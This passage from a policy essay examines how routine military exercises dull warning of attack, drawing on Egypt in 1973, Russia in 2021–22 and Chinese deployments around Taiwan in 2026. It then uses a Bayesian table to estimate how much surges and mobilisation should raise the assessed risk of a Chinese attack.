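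Frequent exercises also make observers less alert. Egypt held repeated exercises and call-ups near the Suez Canal in 1973. Israel mobilised at some expense in May, and no attack came. When Egypt gathered its forces for another exercise in October, Israeli intelligence again thought war unlikely, but the exercise was cover for an attack.

Russia's build-up near Ukraine followed a similar course. In March and April 2021 it massed up to 100,000 troops near the border and described this as a response to a long-planned NATO exercise involving 28,000 troops, as Freymann recounts. Russia then withdrew some of its troops, built up its forces again, and invaded the following February. American intelligence had publicly warned of the second build-up months in advance, but several European governments doubted that President Putin would invade, even though they could see the troops.

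Some analysts thought the Chinese deployments of October and November 2026 simulated the isolation of Taiwan, including Jackson Karas of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *China Rehearses Taiwan Blockade In Unannounced Naval War Drill* (2026). One group of warships operated between Taiwan and Guam, where it could block American help, while others formed a closer ring around the island. UA.News' *Analysts suggest China may be practicing Taiwan isolation* reports that the outer group consisted of four task groups, including one led by the carrier *Liaoning*. Karas suggested that Beijing kept quiet partly to show that it could move quickly from peace to combat. If Yang is right that several separate operations overlapped, the ships' positions are weaker evidence of a plan, though their crews would have gained much of the same experience.

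The shorter warning applies mainly to a blockade, missile strikes or the seizure of a small island. Culver estimates that an invasion might need 150,000 troops in the first wave, and an ordinary exercise doesn't put that many within reach of the beaches. The forces Beijing can assemble unnoticed are probably too small to take Taiwan.

### How much should one surge change the estimate?

Suppose the chance of a Chinese attack in any given quarter is 0.5%, or about 2% a year. Suppose too that a surge of ships and aircraft comes before 80% of attacks but also happens in 20% of quarters without an attack. In 10,000 quarters there would be 50 attacks, 40 of them with a surge beforehand. Of the other 9,950 quarters, 1,990 would have a surge. An attack would therefore follow only 40 of the 2,030 surges, or about 2%.

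After a surge, an attack is four times as likely but still very unlikely. The next table shows how that probability changes if surges become routine, or if observers also look for national mobilisation. It assumes that mobilisation comes before 80% of attacks and happens in only 1% of ordinary quarters.

| What observers see | Chance of an attack that quarter |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5% |
| A surge | 2% |
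| A surge, when half of all ordinary quarters have one | 0.8% |
| A surge and national mobilisation | 62% |
| A surge but no mobilisation | 0.4% |

Once surges happen in half of all ordinary quarters, a surge is very weak evidence of a coming crisis. China can weaken this signal through routine drills, without deceiving anyone about a particular exercise. Mobilisation is much stronger evidence because it is rare in peacetime. If observers are confident that they would have noticed mobilisation, its absence cancels out the effect of a surge on their estimate of the risk.

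The 62% is probably too high, because the calculation treats the two signs as independent. A very large exercise might include both a surge and a partial mobilisation, so the second sign would add less evidence of an attack. The result also depends on the starting probability. If that is the 10% a year implied by Polymarket's prices, a surge alone would raise the chance of an attack that quarter to about 10%.

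Even a 2% risk of war in a single quarter would justify some precautions. Taiwan could disperse its aircraft, and the United States could watch Chinese ports and hospitals more closely, at little cost and without alarming Beijing. Calling up reserves or sending extra aircraft carriers would protect Taiwan better if an attack were coming, but in the 98 cases out of 100 when none was, Chinese analysts would have to judge what the buildup meant.
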